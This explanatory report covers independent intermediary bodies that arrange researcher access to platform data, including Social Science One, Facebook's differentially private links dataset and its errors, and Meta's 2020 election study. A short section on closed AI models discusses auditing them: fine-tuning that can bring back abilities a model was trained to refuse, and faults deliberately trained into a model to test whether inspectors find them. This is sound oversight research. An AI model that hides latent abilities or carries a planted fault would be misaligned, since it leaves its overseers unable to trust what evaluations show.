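# Independent Intermediary Bodies for Researcher Access to Private Company Data

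## Why a third party stands between a company and outside researchers

An independent intermediary body handles part of the process of giving researchers access to a company's data, and neither the company nor the researchers control it. It might check who the applicants are, judge their proposals, store the data, or confirm that the company has supplied what it promised. Most of the bodies discussed here deal with social media companies, which hold detailed records of what people read and share online.

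A political scientist who wants to know whether false news stories changed people's behaviour before an election might ask Facebook for a table with one row for every time a user saw a link, showing the user, the link, the date and whether the user then shared it. Only Facebook can build that table, because nobody else has a record of who saw what. Totals can show that older users saw more false stories than younger ones, but not whether the people who saw the stories were the ones whose behaviour later changed. *Report of the European Digital Media Observatory's Working Group* (2022) states that research into causes needs data on individuals, and that such data are often impossible to anonymise. The Observatory (EDMO) is an EU-funded network of fact-checkers, media literacy experts and academics. The working group also included staff of Google, Twitter and Meta, Facebook's parent company.

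### Why the company refuses

Companies have repeatedly cited privacy law, in particular the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as a reason not to share data with researchers. Removing names from the data does not solve the privacy problem, because a longer record of what a person reads reveals more about that person. The GDPR does not forbid sharing such data for research, and it treats research more leniently than many other uses, but it contains no specific guidance on how a platform might share the data legally.

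Social Science One, founded by Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford, stood between Facebook and outside researchers from 2018. In *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, King and Persily recalled that Facebook sometimes held that the GDPR and the company's settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission kept researchers from analysing individual-level data, even in de-identified or aggregated form. They disagreed, but conceded that Facebook, not they, had paid a five-billion-dollar fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic working as an app developer broke an agreement with Facebook by selling its data to a commercial firm. This is a reasonable defence of Facebook's strict reading, because the company would have to pay if its lawyers were too bold, whereas too much caution would lose researchers a dataset.

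Liability remains a concern after a company shares its data. In a letter attached to the EDMO report, Meta wrote that recipients might misuse data or pass them on to less secure places, and that it was unclear how far each party would then be liable.

Companies also worry about trade secrets and security. *Researchers' access to information from regulated services* (2025), a report by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, records their fear that even a public list of the data they hold could help attackers or expose proprietary algorithms. Ofcom accepted that the concern might be justified but doubted that such a list would by itself create all these risks; much depends on the details. Companies also told Ofcom that a researcher who misread their data could damage their reputation.

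*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives a less charitable account of the same refusals. Evidence that a product does harm can lead to regulation that cuts profits, so a company has reason to keep that evidence from accumulating. Both accounts can be true of the same company at once. An outsider can rarely tell which applies, because a refusal meant to protect users looks the same as one meant to avoid embarrassment. Ofcom found that researchers often struggle to learn why a company turned them down.

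### Why researchers refuse the company's terms

Companies let some academics see their data, usually on the same terms as a consultant. The academic signs a non-disclosure agreement, sees everything she needs, and publishes only what the company approves. *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) describes a standoff in which firms will not give any one person both full access and the freedom to publish. Consultants and employees have full access but can't publish freely, and outside academics who can publish freely don't have the access.

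When a company must approve research before publication, the published record can mislead readers even if every paper in it is sound. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company intervened against it, and say they know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed. Readers therefore cannot tell whether this was the company's first attempt or the first that worked. Control over topics has a similar effect and is harder to detect. A company can tilt a field's overall findings by supporting scientists whose interests already suit it, even if it never interferes with their work.

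Researchers outside any partnership also depend on the company, because it can withdraw access it granted voluntarily. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) borrows the phrase "independence by permission" for this condition. X, formerly Twitter, ended free academic use of its API (an automated channel for requesting data) in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026).

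A third party is attractive because it makes the decisions that neither the company nor the researchers will leave to the other. Meta argued in its letter that a company intrudes on researchers' independence if it reviews their proposals, but cannot know that the data will be safe if nobody does. King and Persily proposed splitting the academics into one group that sees everything but gives up publishing from it and another that publishes freely. Levi and Rajala (2020), in *Alternatives to Social Science One*, considered this approach reasonable for highly sensitive data on individuals but not necessarily for every kind of data.

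### Six jobs, not always one body

"Intermediary" covers several roles. *Unlocking the value of data* (2021), from the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, distinguishes data custodians, which let others analyse confidential data without revealing it, from trusted third parties, which give assurance that a dataset is fit for its purpose. EDMO's 2022 group listed ten functions for an intermediary, and a second group settled on six core ones in EDMO's *Core Tasks and Principles for an Independent Intermediary Body* (2023). Someone also has to store the platforms' data and fund the research, but neither list gives those tasks to the intermediary.

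The table lists six jobs and who did each for the Facebook links data, according to King and Persily's design and Social Science One's *Request for Proposals*.

| Job | What it involves | Who did it for the Facebook links data |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing researchers | Checking affiliation, competence and purpose (vetting) | Social Science One |
| Reviewing proposals | Judging scientific merit, ethics and data protection | Social Science One and its reviewers, after approval by the applicant's university ethics board |
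| Hosting data | Storing the data and running the system on which researchers work | Facebook |
| Checking data | Confirming that the data are complete and fit their description | Social Science One, according to the design |
| Settling disputes | Hearing appeals from researchers and complaints from companies | No separate body; Social Science One could announce publicly that Facebook had broken the agreement |
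| Paying | Funding the staff, the reviews and the research | Eight charitable foundations at first; later calls offered data but no money |

Checking the data is the easiest of these jobs to neglect, but a body that vets researchers perfectly can still give them bad data. In December 2019, Social Science One's European Advisory Committee asked for independent auditors, arguing that every finding depended on trusting platforms to supply complete and accurate data. Mimizuka and colleagues recount that half of the Facebook dataset later turned out to be missing because of production errors.

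Some proposals deliberately divide the intermediary's work among several institutions. Ofcom suggested that technical and governance bodies might share it so that no single institution has to do everything. It was also unsure whether any existing UK authority had the skills to act as intermediary. EDMO's 2023 plan would let the intermediary accredit universities to conduct reviews, partly to keep the intermediary from becoming a bottleneck.

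### From codebook to results

Requests follow a fairly standard order, set out in EDMO's 2022 report. The company first publishes a codebook, which describes a dataset's variables, how the company made them and what their limits are. A researcher needs the codebook to know what to ask for. She then writes a proposal that includes the safeguards she will use, and someone reviews it.

If the proposal passes, the parties sign a data sharing agreement, which sets out what the researcher may do with the data and who is liable if something goes wrong. Facebook would not negotiate its version except where a clause would be illegal in the applicant's country, and more than 90 universities signed it. Social Science One, which chose the researchers, was not a party to it. Researchers told Ofcom that they find such agreements too complex and remain unsure what they permit.

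Researchers often work in a secure processing environment, also called a clean room or enclave, which is a controlled computer system where they can analyse data but not take it away. Facebook's was a server with no connection to the internet. The HathiTrust Research Center, which holds a large collection of digitised texts, has a stricter system in which researchers send in code and receive only the output, so they never see the underlying material. EDMO's group considered this approach for platform data but decided against it because researchers could not explore the data or correct faults in their code.

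How much a researcher can learn depends on the form of the data. In pseudonymised data, each row still describes one person, but a code replaces the name. Anyone with the key can recover the name, and others may recognise the person from the remaining data, so the GDPR still counts such data as personal. Aggregated data, such as the links dataset that Facebook eventually released, consist of totals for groups. *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set* (Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues, 2020) describes figures for each link by month, country, age and gender. A row might give the number of times French women aged 25 to 34 viewed one article in one month, but nothing about any individual woman.

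Facebook also applied differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise so that results reveal almost nothing about any one person. King and Persily judged the effect of the noise tolerable in most situations, comparable to working with a large sample instead of the full data. EDMO's group was more worried, because the method limits how many analyses a researcher can run and small datasets need more noise. The larger difficulty for the political scientist's question is that totals, even without noise, do not follow individuals over time.

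### Two different Article 40s

Two EU laws are relevant to researcher access, and the important provision in each is Article 40. Article 40 of the GDPR lets a sector write a code of conduct that explains how to comply with privacy law in its own circumstances. A data protection authority must approve the code, and an accredited body must monitor compliance. EDMO's 2022 group drafted such a code for platforms and researchers. Companies that are willing to share data can use a code like this to do so lawfully, but it doesn't require any company to share.

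Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with more than about 45 million users in the EU to give researchers access to data. Under paragraph 4, a national regulator called the Digital Services Coordinator vets researchers who study risks to EU society and sends the company a formal order for the data, known as a reasoned request. Much of this work falls to Ireland, where many of the companies have their European base. Coimisiún na Meán (2025), the Irish media regulator, said it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered. Under paragraph 12, which covers publicly available data, researchers apply to the company itself.

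The DSA has its own codes of conduct, separate from those under the GDPR. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the board of Europe's data protection authorities, address how the two sets of codes relate and call for those authorities to help draw up the DSA codes.

### Closed AI models and fine-tuning

EDMO's 2023 paper included generative AI companies among the holders of data that researchers need. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the services subject to the DSA's strictest rules, as Peers notes in *Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine because, as Bruns notes in the conference report *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), the DSA has no category for very large AI platforms.

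Some AI research, however, needs more than data. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on text. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights and how it behaves. If a company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can fine-tune the model. If the model is closed, the company keeps the weights private. Outsiders can send the model questions, and some companies offer customers limited fine-tuning, but the company decides which models and examples to allow.

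Researchers who can only question a model learn how it behaves, but not what it could do after a little more training. If a model refuses to help with something dangerous, its developer may have removed the ability or only trained the model to refuse. The second explanation becomes much more likely if a short round of fine-tuning on harmless examples brings the ability back. Researchers might also deliberately train a fault into a model to test whether inspectors who do not know about it can find it. The company has reasons to refuse this kind of access too, because its weights are among its most valuable secrets and a model that an outsider has retrained may be more dangerous than the original.

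The existing bodies arranged access to records of people's behaviour. Their history is therefore indirect evidence about whether an independent intermediary could arrange this kind of access, called training access, to the most capable closed models.

### The main cases by date

- **April 2018:** Facebook announces the partnership with academics that becomes Social Science One, according to The Harvard Crimson.
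- **July 2018:** Social Science One opens to the public, as Campus Technology reported in *Independent Research Commission Makes Facebook Data Available for Academic Study* (2018).
- **February 2020:** Facebook releases the links data nearly two years after promising them, as Axios reported in *Facebook finally gives researchers access to promised data* (2020).
- **2020:** Meta and outside academics begin a joint study of the US election.
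- **May 2022:** EDMO's working group publishes its draft GDPR code and calls for an intermediary body.
- **May 2023:** EDMO convenes sixteen people from platforms, universities and civil society to design that body.
- **October 2023:** EDMO starts a pilot of the DSA procedure; EDMO (2024) lists regulators, a French data repository and a scholar leading a mock intermediary among those taking part.
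- **July 2025:** Ofcom sets out three models of intermediary for the UK, weeks after Parliament gives the government power to create an access scheme.
- **August 2026:** The European Commission brings ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules.

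## Social Science One and Facebook, 2018 to 2021

### A bargain after Cambridge Analytica

According to Financial Advisor, Gary King met Facebook executives in March 2018 to argue for sharing more data with academics, and left without a commitment. Then the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. King (2025) recalls in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Privacy Protected Data* that within days the company asked him to study the 2016 US election. He replied that he needed both full access and the freedom to publish, and that Facebook would give him only one.

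King and Persily argue that researchers need more than the data, because a sound conclusion depends on the whole chain of evidence from events in the world to the numbers in the table, and part of that chain runs through the company's unpublished policies and systems. If people share fewer false stories one month, they may have become more careful, or Facebook's engineers may have changed which posts people see. The table looks the same in both cases, so someone has to examine the company's internal policies and systems to tell the difference.

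In King and Persily's two-group model, a commission of senior academics would arrange the data for the outside academics who published. It would also vouch for the data, so that other scholars could trust results based on data from a company they did not trust.

### How the design worked

More than 80 academics served on the commission, but only a "core group" signed confidentiality agreements. Members of the core group could question Facebook's data scientists and ask about any relevant product, policy or system. In return, they needed the company's approval to publish anything based on what they learned, and they could not apply for the grants. Other commission members could apply, subject to conflict-of-interest rules. Foundations, not Facebook, were to pay the core group.

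A project would go through these steps:

1. Facebook, the funders and Social Science One agree on a broad topic, in this case social media's effects on democracy and elections.
2. The core group learns how Facebook's systems work and picks questions that some part of the data could answer.
3. Social Science One issues an open call. Universities apply on behalf of their staff, who need approval from an ethics board first.
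4. Independent reviewers assess each proposal and a panel discusses it, much as at the US National Science Foundation. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), a US non-profit that supports social research, helps run the reviews. Ethicists then advise on the proposals that pass.
5. The commission makes the final decision.
6. The university signs a contract that Social Science One has negotiated in advance, the SSRC pays the grant, and Facebook opens the data.

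The commission made the final decision on proposals because its core group had confidential information that reviewers lacked. A promising proposal might touch on a secret lawsuit or an unannounced product, and Facebook might then withdraw from the whole arrangement. But this meant that an applicant could be rejected for a reason no one was allowed to tell her.

Funding came from eight foundations with different political outlooks, including the Charles Koch Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Hewlett Foundation. They pooled their money so that no study depended on one donor, and they had no formal role in approving grants. King and Persily hoped that the mix of foundations would reassure readers who distrusted one of them.

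The commission's main leverage over Facebook was publicity. If Facebook withheld information the commission needed, Social Science One had a duty to report this publicly and did not need the company's permission. This leverage was awkward to use, because denouncing Facebook could jeopardize the access the commission existed to arrange. The model included no fine or other penalty for late data.

### The powers Facebook kept

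Facebook and the foundations jointly appointed the first co-chairs, who chose the other members. The general topic also required Facebook's agreement. The company described the work as "entirely prospective", meaning that it would concern upcoming elections, whereas the original request was for a study of 2016. Facebook could intervene if a project would break the law, interfere with litigation, violate privacy, or compromise the company's proprietary information or competitive standing.

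King and Persily defended these powers on practical grounds. They wrote that no firm would take part without them and that foundations and governments also limit the topics they will fund. The comparison with funders is weakened by Facebook's sole control of its records, since a scholar whom one foundation turns down can ask another. The phrase "competitive standing" is also loose enough to cover much research that would embarrass the company. Still, these powers turned out to matter less than Facebook's failure to deliver the data on time. By the founders' own account, the company let them approve researchers without interfering.

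### Grants without the promised data

Facebook announced the first grants in April 2019. Schrage and Nayak's *First Grants Announced for Independent Research on Social Media's Impact on Democracy* reported that they went to more than 60 researchers from 30 institutions in 11 countries. The researchers could use CrowdTangle and a library of political advertisements immediately, but had to wait for a training session in June to use the links dataset. The version on offer would be limited to links that about 100 or more users had shared publicly, with share totals, the country where each link was most popular and any fact-checkers' ratings. It would not show how many people had seen a link, or their ages.

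By August the funders had lost patience. In a letter partly published by the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), they wrote that the 83 selected scholars had only a portion of the data they had been led to expect. Some could not complete their approved research. Facebook could not give a firm date for the rest of the data, so the funders set a deadline of 30 September and recommended winding the project down if the company missed it. The SSRC immediately stopped reviewing new proposals but promised existing grantees their full grants whether or not the data arrived.

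Social Science One replied in a joint statement with Facebook. The two organisations thanked the funders for supporting a "planned one year term", promised more data and listed what researchers could already study. They did not mention the missing data. It was an odd time for a joint statement, because the commission was meant to tell the public when Facebook broke its promises, and the funders had just described a broken promise in some detail.

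In September Facebook released an interim dataset, which Social Science One put at about 32 million links and 544 million values. *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research on social media's impact* (Nayak, 2020) describes its contents as share counts, fact-checkers' ratings and users' reports of spam, hate speech and false news. Despite the release, the Hewlett Foundation announced on 1 October that it and its partner foundations would give no further support and that the original project would end at the close of the year, though it expected most of the scholars already accepted to receive their money.

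The funders disagreed about whom to blame. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that John Arnold, whose foundation was one of the eight, was not convinced that Facebook had acted in bad faith but found it hard to look back without some cynicism. Jesse Blumenthal of the Charles Koch Institute thought everyone had acted in good faith. He pointed to the difficulty of supplying data to researchers in many countries, each with its own privacy rules.

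On 11 December 2019, Social Science One's European Advisory Committee called the situation "untenable". King and Persily also signed, making the statement the closest thing to the public report their design required. The signatories wrote of "eternal delays" and judged the interim data to have extremely limited scientific value. They wanted Facebook, Google and Twitter to publish formal analyses of the legal barriers the companies cited. They also wanted "safe harbours" where scholars could analyse sensitive personal data under strict limits. They asked for both by mid-2020. But they also gave Facebook considerable credit for being the first company to try a partnership of this kind.

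### The release of February 2020

The full dataset arrived two months later. It covered about 38 million links that users had shared publicly between January 2017 and July 2019, and contained more than 10 trillion numbers. For the first time, outside researchers could see how many people had viewed a link as well as how many had clicked on it or shared it. Messing's team at Facebook, which built the dataset, also divided the US figures by users' political leaning, estimated from the political pages they followed (Messing, 2020, *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release*).

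King and Persily had expected the job to take two months, but it took twenty. They spent most of that time negotiating with Facebook over its increasingly conservative view of privacy law, getting different groups inside the company to agree, and waiting for it to build secure systems. When they opened the first call for proposals, they had believed that the legal and political problems were resolved. According to Nayak, Facebook spent more than $11 million and had over 20 full-time staff on the project. King later said that Facebook's original plan for sharing the data was illegal.

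Senior people seem to have made the promise in a crisis, before anyone had checked whether Facebook could lawfully keep it. This explanation fits the history better than mere stalling, which a company can do more cheaply. The result still suited Facebook in one respect, because the data began in January 2017, after the US election and the Brexit referendum that had prompted the public's questions.

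The founders had thought that aggregating the data, vetting researchers and monitoring every analysis would protect privacy well enough, but Facebook's lawyers disagreed. After more than a year of discussion, the two sides settled on differential privacy, which the founders accepted as "a technological solution to a political problem".

### What the noise does

Differential privacy rests on a comparison between two datasets that are identical except for one entry. Suppose that one of them includes a particular woman's share of a particular link and the other does not. A method of publishing statistics is differentially private if its results would look almost the same in both cases. In the simplest version, the method must satisfy this condition for every set of possible results S:

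Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

Here x and x′ are the two datasets and M is the method, which includes some randomness. When ε is close to zero, e^ε is close to one, so no result is much more likely with the woman's share than without it. Anyone who sees the published figures can then learn almost nothing about whether she shared the link.

Facebook used a variant from Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*. Their condition limits the Rényi divergence, written D_α, which measures how easily an observer could tell two sets of probabilities apart:

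D_α(M(x) ‖ M(x′)) ≤ ρα, for every α greater than 1

A smaller ρ means more privacy. If the method adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and one action can change a count by at most one, then ρ = 1/(2σ²), so more noise lowers ρ.

*Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026) gives σ as 14 for shares and 2,228 for views. Views need more noise because people see far more links than they share. With a σ of 14, ρ is about 0.0026. A published count of 120 shares, for example, is only about 10 percent more likely if the true count is 101 than if it is 100, so nobody can use it to work out whether the 101st person shared the link. The guarantee covers single actions, but according to Meta's *URL Shares FAQ*, it also partly protects a user's activity as a whole.

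The same noise can obscure the counts for a link that few people shared. Suppose a link first appeared in January 2017 and French users shared it 120 times in total. The dataset splits those shares into 651 counts, one for each combination of 31 months, seven age groups and three gender categories, and gives no overall French total. Each count has its own noise. If three women aged 25 to 34 shared the link in one month, the published count for that group will usually fall between −24 and 30, and about four times in ten it will be below zero.

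Adding up all 651 counts increases the noise because the errors accumulate. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of 14 × √651, or about 357, roughly three times the true figure of 120. Meta advises researchers to keep only the period just after a link first appears, when people engage with it most. Using a single month, which has 21 counts, reduces the noise to about 64, still more than half the true figure.

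The noise affects popular links much less. If French users shared a link 500,000 times, an error of 357 is less than a tenth of one percent. Averaging across many links also reduces the noise. Over 10,000 rarely shared links, the noise in the average total falls to about 3.6, which is why King and Persily could compare the data to a large sample. That comparison suits research on broad patterns, but it doesn't help someone trace a hoax that spread through a few hundred obscure links.

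Noise also distorts calculations that look unrelated to small counts. *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* (Evans and King, 2022) shows that it can shrink a statistical relationship, exaggerate it or even reverse its sign. Suppose a researcher estimates how many extra views come with each extra share, and the true share counts vary between links as much as the noise does. Half of the variation in her share figures is then noise, and her estimate will be half its true size. Facebook disclosed how much noise it added, so a researcher can correct for it and recover the right answer, with a wider margin of error. Evans and King released free software that does this, and Facebook produced its own version in another programming language.

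Giglietto and Marino's study illustrates how much of the data remained usable despite the noise. Of about 14.8 million links, they kept the 236,341, or about 1.6 percent, whose figures clearly stood out from the noise. They then narrowed these to 130,448 links from news sites with a quality rating, which averaged about 15 million views each. Links with strongly partisan audiences reached fewer people than their shares would suggest, and this penalty grew sharply in the months before the 2020 election. Giglietto and Marino take the changes in the penalty as strong evidence that Facebook was actively limiting the reach of partisan material. The finding is an association, and other events of 2020 may have contributed, but the study addresses a question about Facebook's own conduct of the kind the project was supposed to answer.

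### The cut-off at 100 shares

Facebook had also left out every link with fewer than about 100 public shares, to keep researchers from seeing links to things like family photo albums or personal payment pages. The rule attracted less attention than the noise, but it probably did more harm to simple descriptions of what people read on Facebook.

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, tested it against browsing data that the research company Nielsen recorded from a panel of US desktop users. These data had no noise and no cut-off. They took 1,000 random links that panel members had clicked in Facebook's feed in December 2018 and sorted them by website. "Fake news" here is a broad category of 624 sites that earlier researchers, fact-checkers and journalists had identified as false, deceptive, low-quality or extremely partisan.

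| Share of clicks, December 2018 | Nielsen panel, all links | Facebook dataset | Nielsen links that also appear in the Facebook dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 2.5% | 10% | 7% |
| Other news | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| Not news | 74% | 52% | 55% |

A researcher who relied on the Facebook dataset would have concluded that fake news received four times its real share of clicks. The likely cause is the cut-off, because the two sources became much more alike when Allen and colleagues removed the panel's links that were missing from Facebook's data (last column). About 84 percent of the panel's fake news links had passed the cut-off, but only 23 percent of its non-news links had. People click on shoe advertisements without sharing them publicly, whereas publishers of fake news want their stories shared.

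Allen and colleagues recommended dropping the 100-share cut-off and relying on noise alone, or else naming only the website for rarely shared links. A lower cut-off might not help much, because a good part of the distortion appeared between links with no public shares and links with one. They also warned against comparing countries, because a false story in India can reach 100 shares far more easily than one in a small country.

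The cut-off also distorts trends over time. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* reports that sharing rose and fell in almost the same way across very different countries between 2017 and 2021. It attributes this pattern to changes in how Facebook ranked posts, which changed how many links reached 100 shares. A surge that looked like a response to COVID-19 had mostly begun in mid-2019. King and Persily had warned that outsiders can't interpret data without knowing what the company was doing at the time, which the commission was supposed to tell them.

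### Half of US users go missing

In August 2021 Facebook published a list of the most viewed links, pages and posts in the US. *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (Stepanov, 2021) presented it as the first of a quarterly series. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino, who had signed the "untenable" statement in 2019, compared the list with the Social Science One data. According to Engadget, he found that the two did not match and told Facebook.

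The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the error he had found left out about half of Facebook's US users, those who had not engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. Facebook told researchers that the data for other countries appeared to be accurate. It called the omission a technical error and apologised by email and on a call with 47 people, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021). Only the US data divided users by political leaning, so users with no political score most likely dropped out when Facebook's staff made that division.

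Persily, who was no longer co-chair, called the error an outrage and "a fundamental breach of promises", according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. He said it showed why governments should force companies to share data securely.

How much the error damaged published work depended on the research question. Allen and colleagues repeated their analysis with corrected data in *Addendum to: Research note* (2022). The estimated share of clicks on fake news fell from 10 percent to 7 percent, so the dataset still overstated the problem, but by about three times instead of four. Their main conclusion held. The missing users had clicked on fake news less than other users, so the error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which is decent evidence that nobody at the company planned it. Studies of political division in the US were probably more affected,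 because researchers had unknowingly left out the people with the weakest political attachments.

### Why the commission did not catch it

Giglietto used a public report and the same data as every other approved researcher. The commission's core group had a right to far more information. It could have asked how many US users the dataset covered and compared that number with Facebook's own total, which would have exposed the error in an afternoon. King and Persily had promised that the commission would certify the data, but flawed US data stayed in use for about two years.

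Part of the explanation may be that nobody had the job of checking the data. The design gave senior professors the right to ask questions, but it provided no auditors, no list of tests and no requirement to publish the results before each release. By their own account, the founders spent most of the first twenty months negotiating with Facebook. The right to see everything is of little use unless somebody has time to examine the data, which in raw form came to a billion gigabytes.

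The founders, King and Persily, also spent two years helping to build the dataset, and its documentation lists them as authors alongside Facebook staff. Their involvement helped get the data out, but it made them less than ideal inspectors of it. They seem to have recognised this, because in December 2019 they joined the European committee in asking for independent auditors to do what their own commission had promised.

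Ordinary researchers had few ways to notice the error. Meta turned down many requests for basic summaries of the data because each additional statistic weakens the privacy guarantee. It also discouraged researchers from using other datasets to work out true totals, because different sources count different things. That caution is reasonable for anyone who needs a precise estimate, but people find large errors by making rough comparisons with outside sources. Allen and colleagues' first paper already contained a clue, since fake news made up 7 percent of clicks in its filtered panel and 10 percent in Facebook's data. At the time, a difference between desktop and mobile users could have explained the gap, but the two figures matched after the correction.

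### The critics and the founders

Some scholars, including Philip Howard of Oxford, never thought the terms justified the time and effort. Howard told Times Higher Education that he could not see why researchers who had already passed peer review and ethics checks at a body such as the European Research Council needed a second approval from Social Science One. Researchers also had to work on Facebook's systems instead of their own.

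The European committee complained of unequal treatment, asking why Facebook could review and approve many businesses for automated access to its data but could not do the same for scientists. Levi and Rajala, who were sympathetic to the project, point to arrangements in which a company gives any researcher whatever data it is comfortable sharing, and they argue that pursuing a complete archive should not delay the release of part of it. The record of 2019 supports their argument, since grantees waited months for an ambitious dataset when a modest one might have come sooner. However, a company that releases only what it is comfortable sharing is unlikely to release data on how many people saw false stories.

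The most serious charge is that the arrangement let Facebook look cooperative while it kept control. The company helped choose the co-chairs, set the limits of the topic, stored the data and decided how to alter them. King and Persily answered that the alternative was no data at all. They wrote in 2020 that the original data were "not on offer" and that Facebook had kept its promise to let them choose researchers and not interfere with their findings. Nayak describes one exception, a limited check before publication to ensure that papers did not reveal confidential or personal information.

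The founders are right about selection and publication. Neither the funders nor the European committee accused Facebook of choosing the researchers or suppressing a paper, which the two-group model was designed to prevent. The failures came from Facebook's control over which data it supplied, when it supplied them and whether they were correct, and the commission had little means of influencing these except persuasion. King and Persily drew much the same lesson when they announced the 2020 release, calling for regulators to protect companies that share data for research and even to require them to share it.

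### What Social Science One does now

Social Science One still takes applications for the links dataset, with quarterly deadlines, according to its call for proposals. Researchers continue to publish from the dataset, and the version that Giglietto and Marino used had grown to about 68 million links. The data in that version ended in October 2022, although Meta's FAQ describes updates every January and July.

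The links data were supposed to be the first of many datasets. Meta used a different arrangement when it worked with outside academics to study the 2020 US election. Meta's own employees handled the individual-level data that Social Science One had never been able to obtain.

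## Meta's 2020 election study and the University of Michigan data archive

### A study run jointly with Facebook

In August 2020, six months after it released the links data, Facebook announced that it would study with outside academics how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, avoided two problems that had delayed the links data. It collected records during the campaign instead of assembling them years later, and it asked participants for consent to use their individual-level data. Facebook (2020) expected 200,000 to 400,000 US adults to take part. Some would answer surveys, some would leave Facebook or Instagram for a while, and some would see a different selection of posts. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys and arranged for participants to be matched to voting records, which Facebook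 would never hold.

Social Science One helped start the project, and two of its committee chairs, Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, led the outside team. They picked 15 more academics for their expertise. This process was much more restrictive than Social Science One's own open calls. Facebook said it had not chosen the researchers and had signed the same published contract with them as with Social Science One's grantees.

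Facebook paid for the study but did not pay the academics. Tucker told the journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) that taking no money from the company was "crucial to our independence". Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them use the raw data. King had faced much the same choice in 2018. This group refused to become employees, so Meta's own researchers handled the raw records of individual users. The outside academics checked the code and could watch over a shared screen as Meta's staff ran it.

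Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* describes an agreement that gave the academic lead authors the final say over research decisions and writing, and let Meta reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. As with the links data, the company could check papers for confidential or personal information but could not reject them. Both sides registered their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, so that readers could check whether the team had dropped an unwelcome result.

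### What the observer was asked to do

Facebook also invited Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to watch the project and comment on it publicly. The company announced that he would publish an account of the process "in order to validate" the safeguards. Wagner described a broader role when Hendrix (2023) interviewed him for *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. He called himself an independent arbiter who would judge whether Meta had steered the academics towards work that made it look good, whether they had kept to their own rules, and whether other projects should copy the arrangement.

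He started in June 2020 and stayed for three years. He sat in on 350 online meetings and two days of in-person meetings, more than 500 hours in all, and conducted 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and the academic team. He also read emails, drafts, governing documents and journal reviews. He did not help choose the studies and could not stop any of them.

### "Independence by permission"

Wagner published his assessment in *Science* in July 2023, alongside the first papers. He called the research rigorous, transparent and ethical, but concluded that it was not a model for future collaborations. The academics were independent only because Meta allowed it, which he called "independence by permission". Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) quotes his closing argument that such independence "is not independent at all" and that a few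 chosen researchers would get remarkable data while giving up independence.

Wagner set out conditions that truly independent research would have to meet. A study should not rely entirely on the company's money, and researchers should have the raw data. The 2020 study met neither condition. Researchers should also be able to learn from people inside the company how its systems work, and Wagner's evidence on this was mixed. The academics learned a great deal about how Meta stores and organises data, but former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer more.

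The lead researchers on one paper wanted data on who was connected to whom, but Meta would not provide it for individuals. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of the academics expressed regret about not having the data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have used network data. When the academic pointed out that Meta had refused, the Meta researcher explained that another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Outside academics are no better placed to tell, because they cannot ask for data they do not know exists.

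Wagner also thought academics should guide the order of work. The team had some 17 papers to write, and Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments on the platform first, having told him that they expected these to show the smallest effects. There were innocent reasons for the advice, since experiments are quicker to analyse and appeal to leading journals, and the academics agreed. Even so, the first headlines were largely about Facebook not having changed people's politics, while a broader paper on what circulated on Facebook had to wait.

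Meta also turned down proposals to create new features and test whether they reduced polarisation, according to Wagner. The academics could switch off existing features or have participants leave the platform. This refusal is hard to fit under the three agreed grounds unless "practical" covers any engineering work the company did not want to do. It also limited what the study could find, because testing existing features cannot show whether a better design was available.

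Some of the academics' own safeguards would be hard to copy. They worked without pay from the project and used their universities' resources to hire assistants and a public relations firm. Wagner doubted that researchers in many other countries could afford to do the same.

### How Meta and the academics answered

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence" and that nobody at Meta had the authority to restrict their findings. Columbia Journalism Review reported that several of the researchers and Wagner agreed that Meta had supplied virtually all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research. Tucker told Times Higher Education that the findings showed the value of platforms opening their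 data to outsiders.

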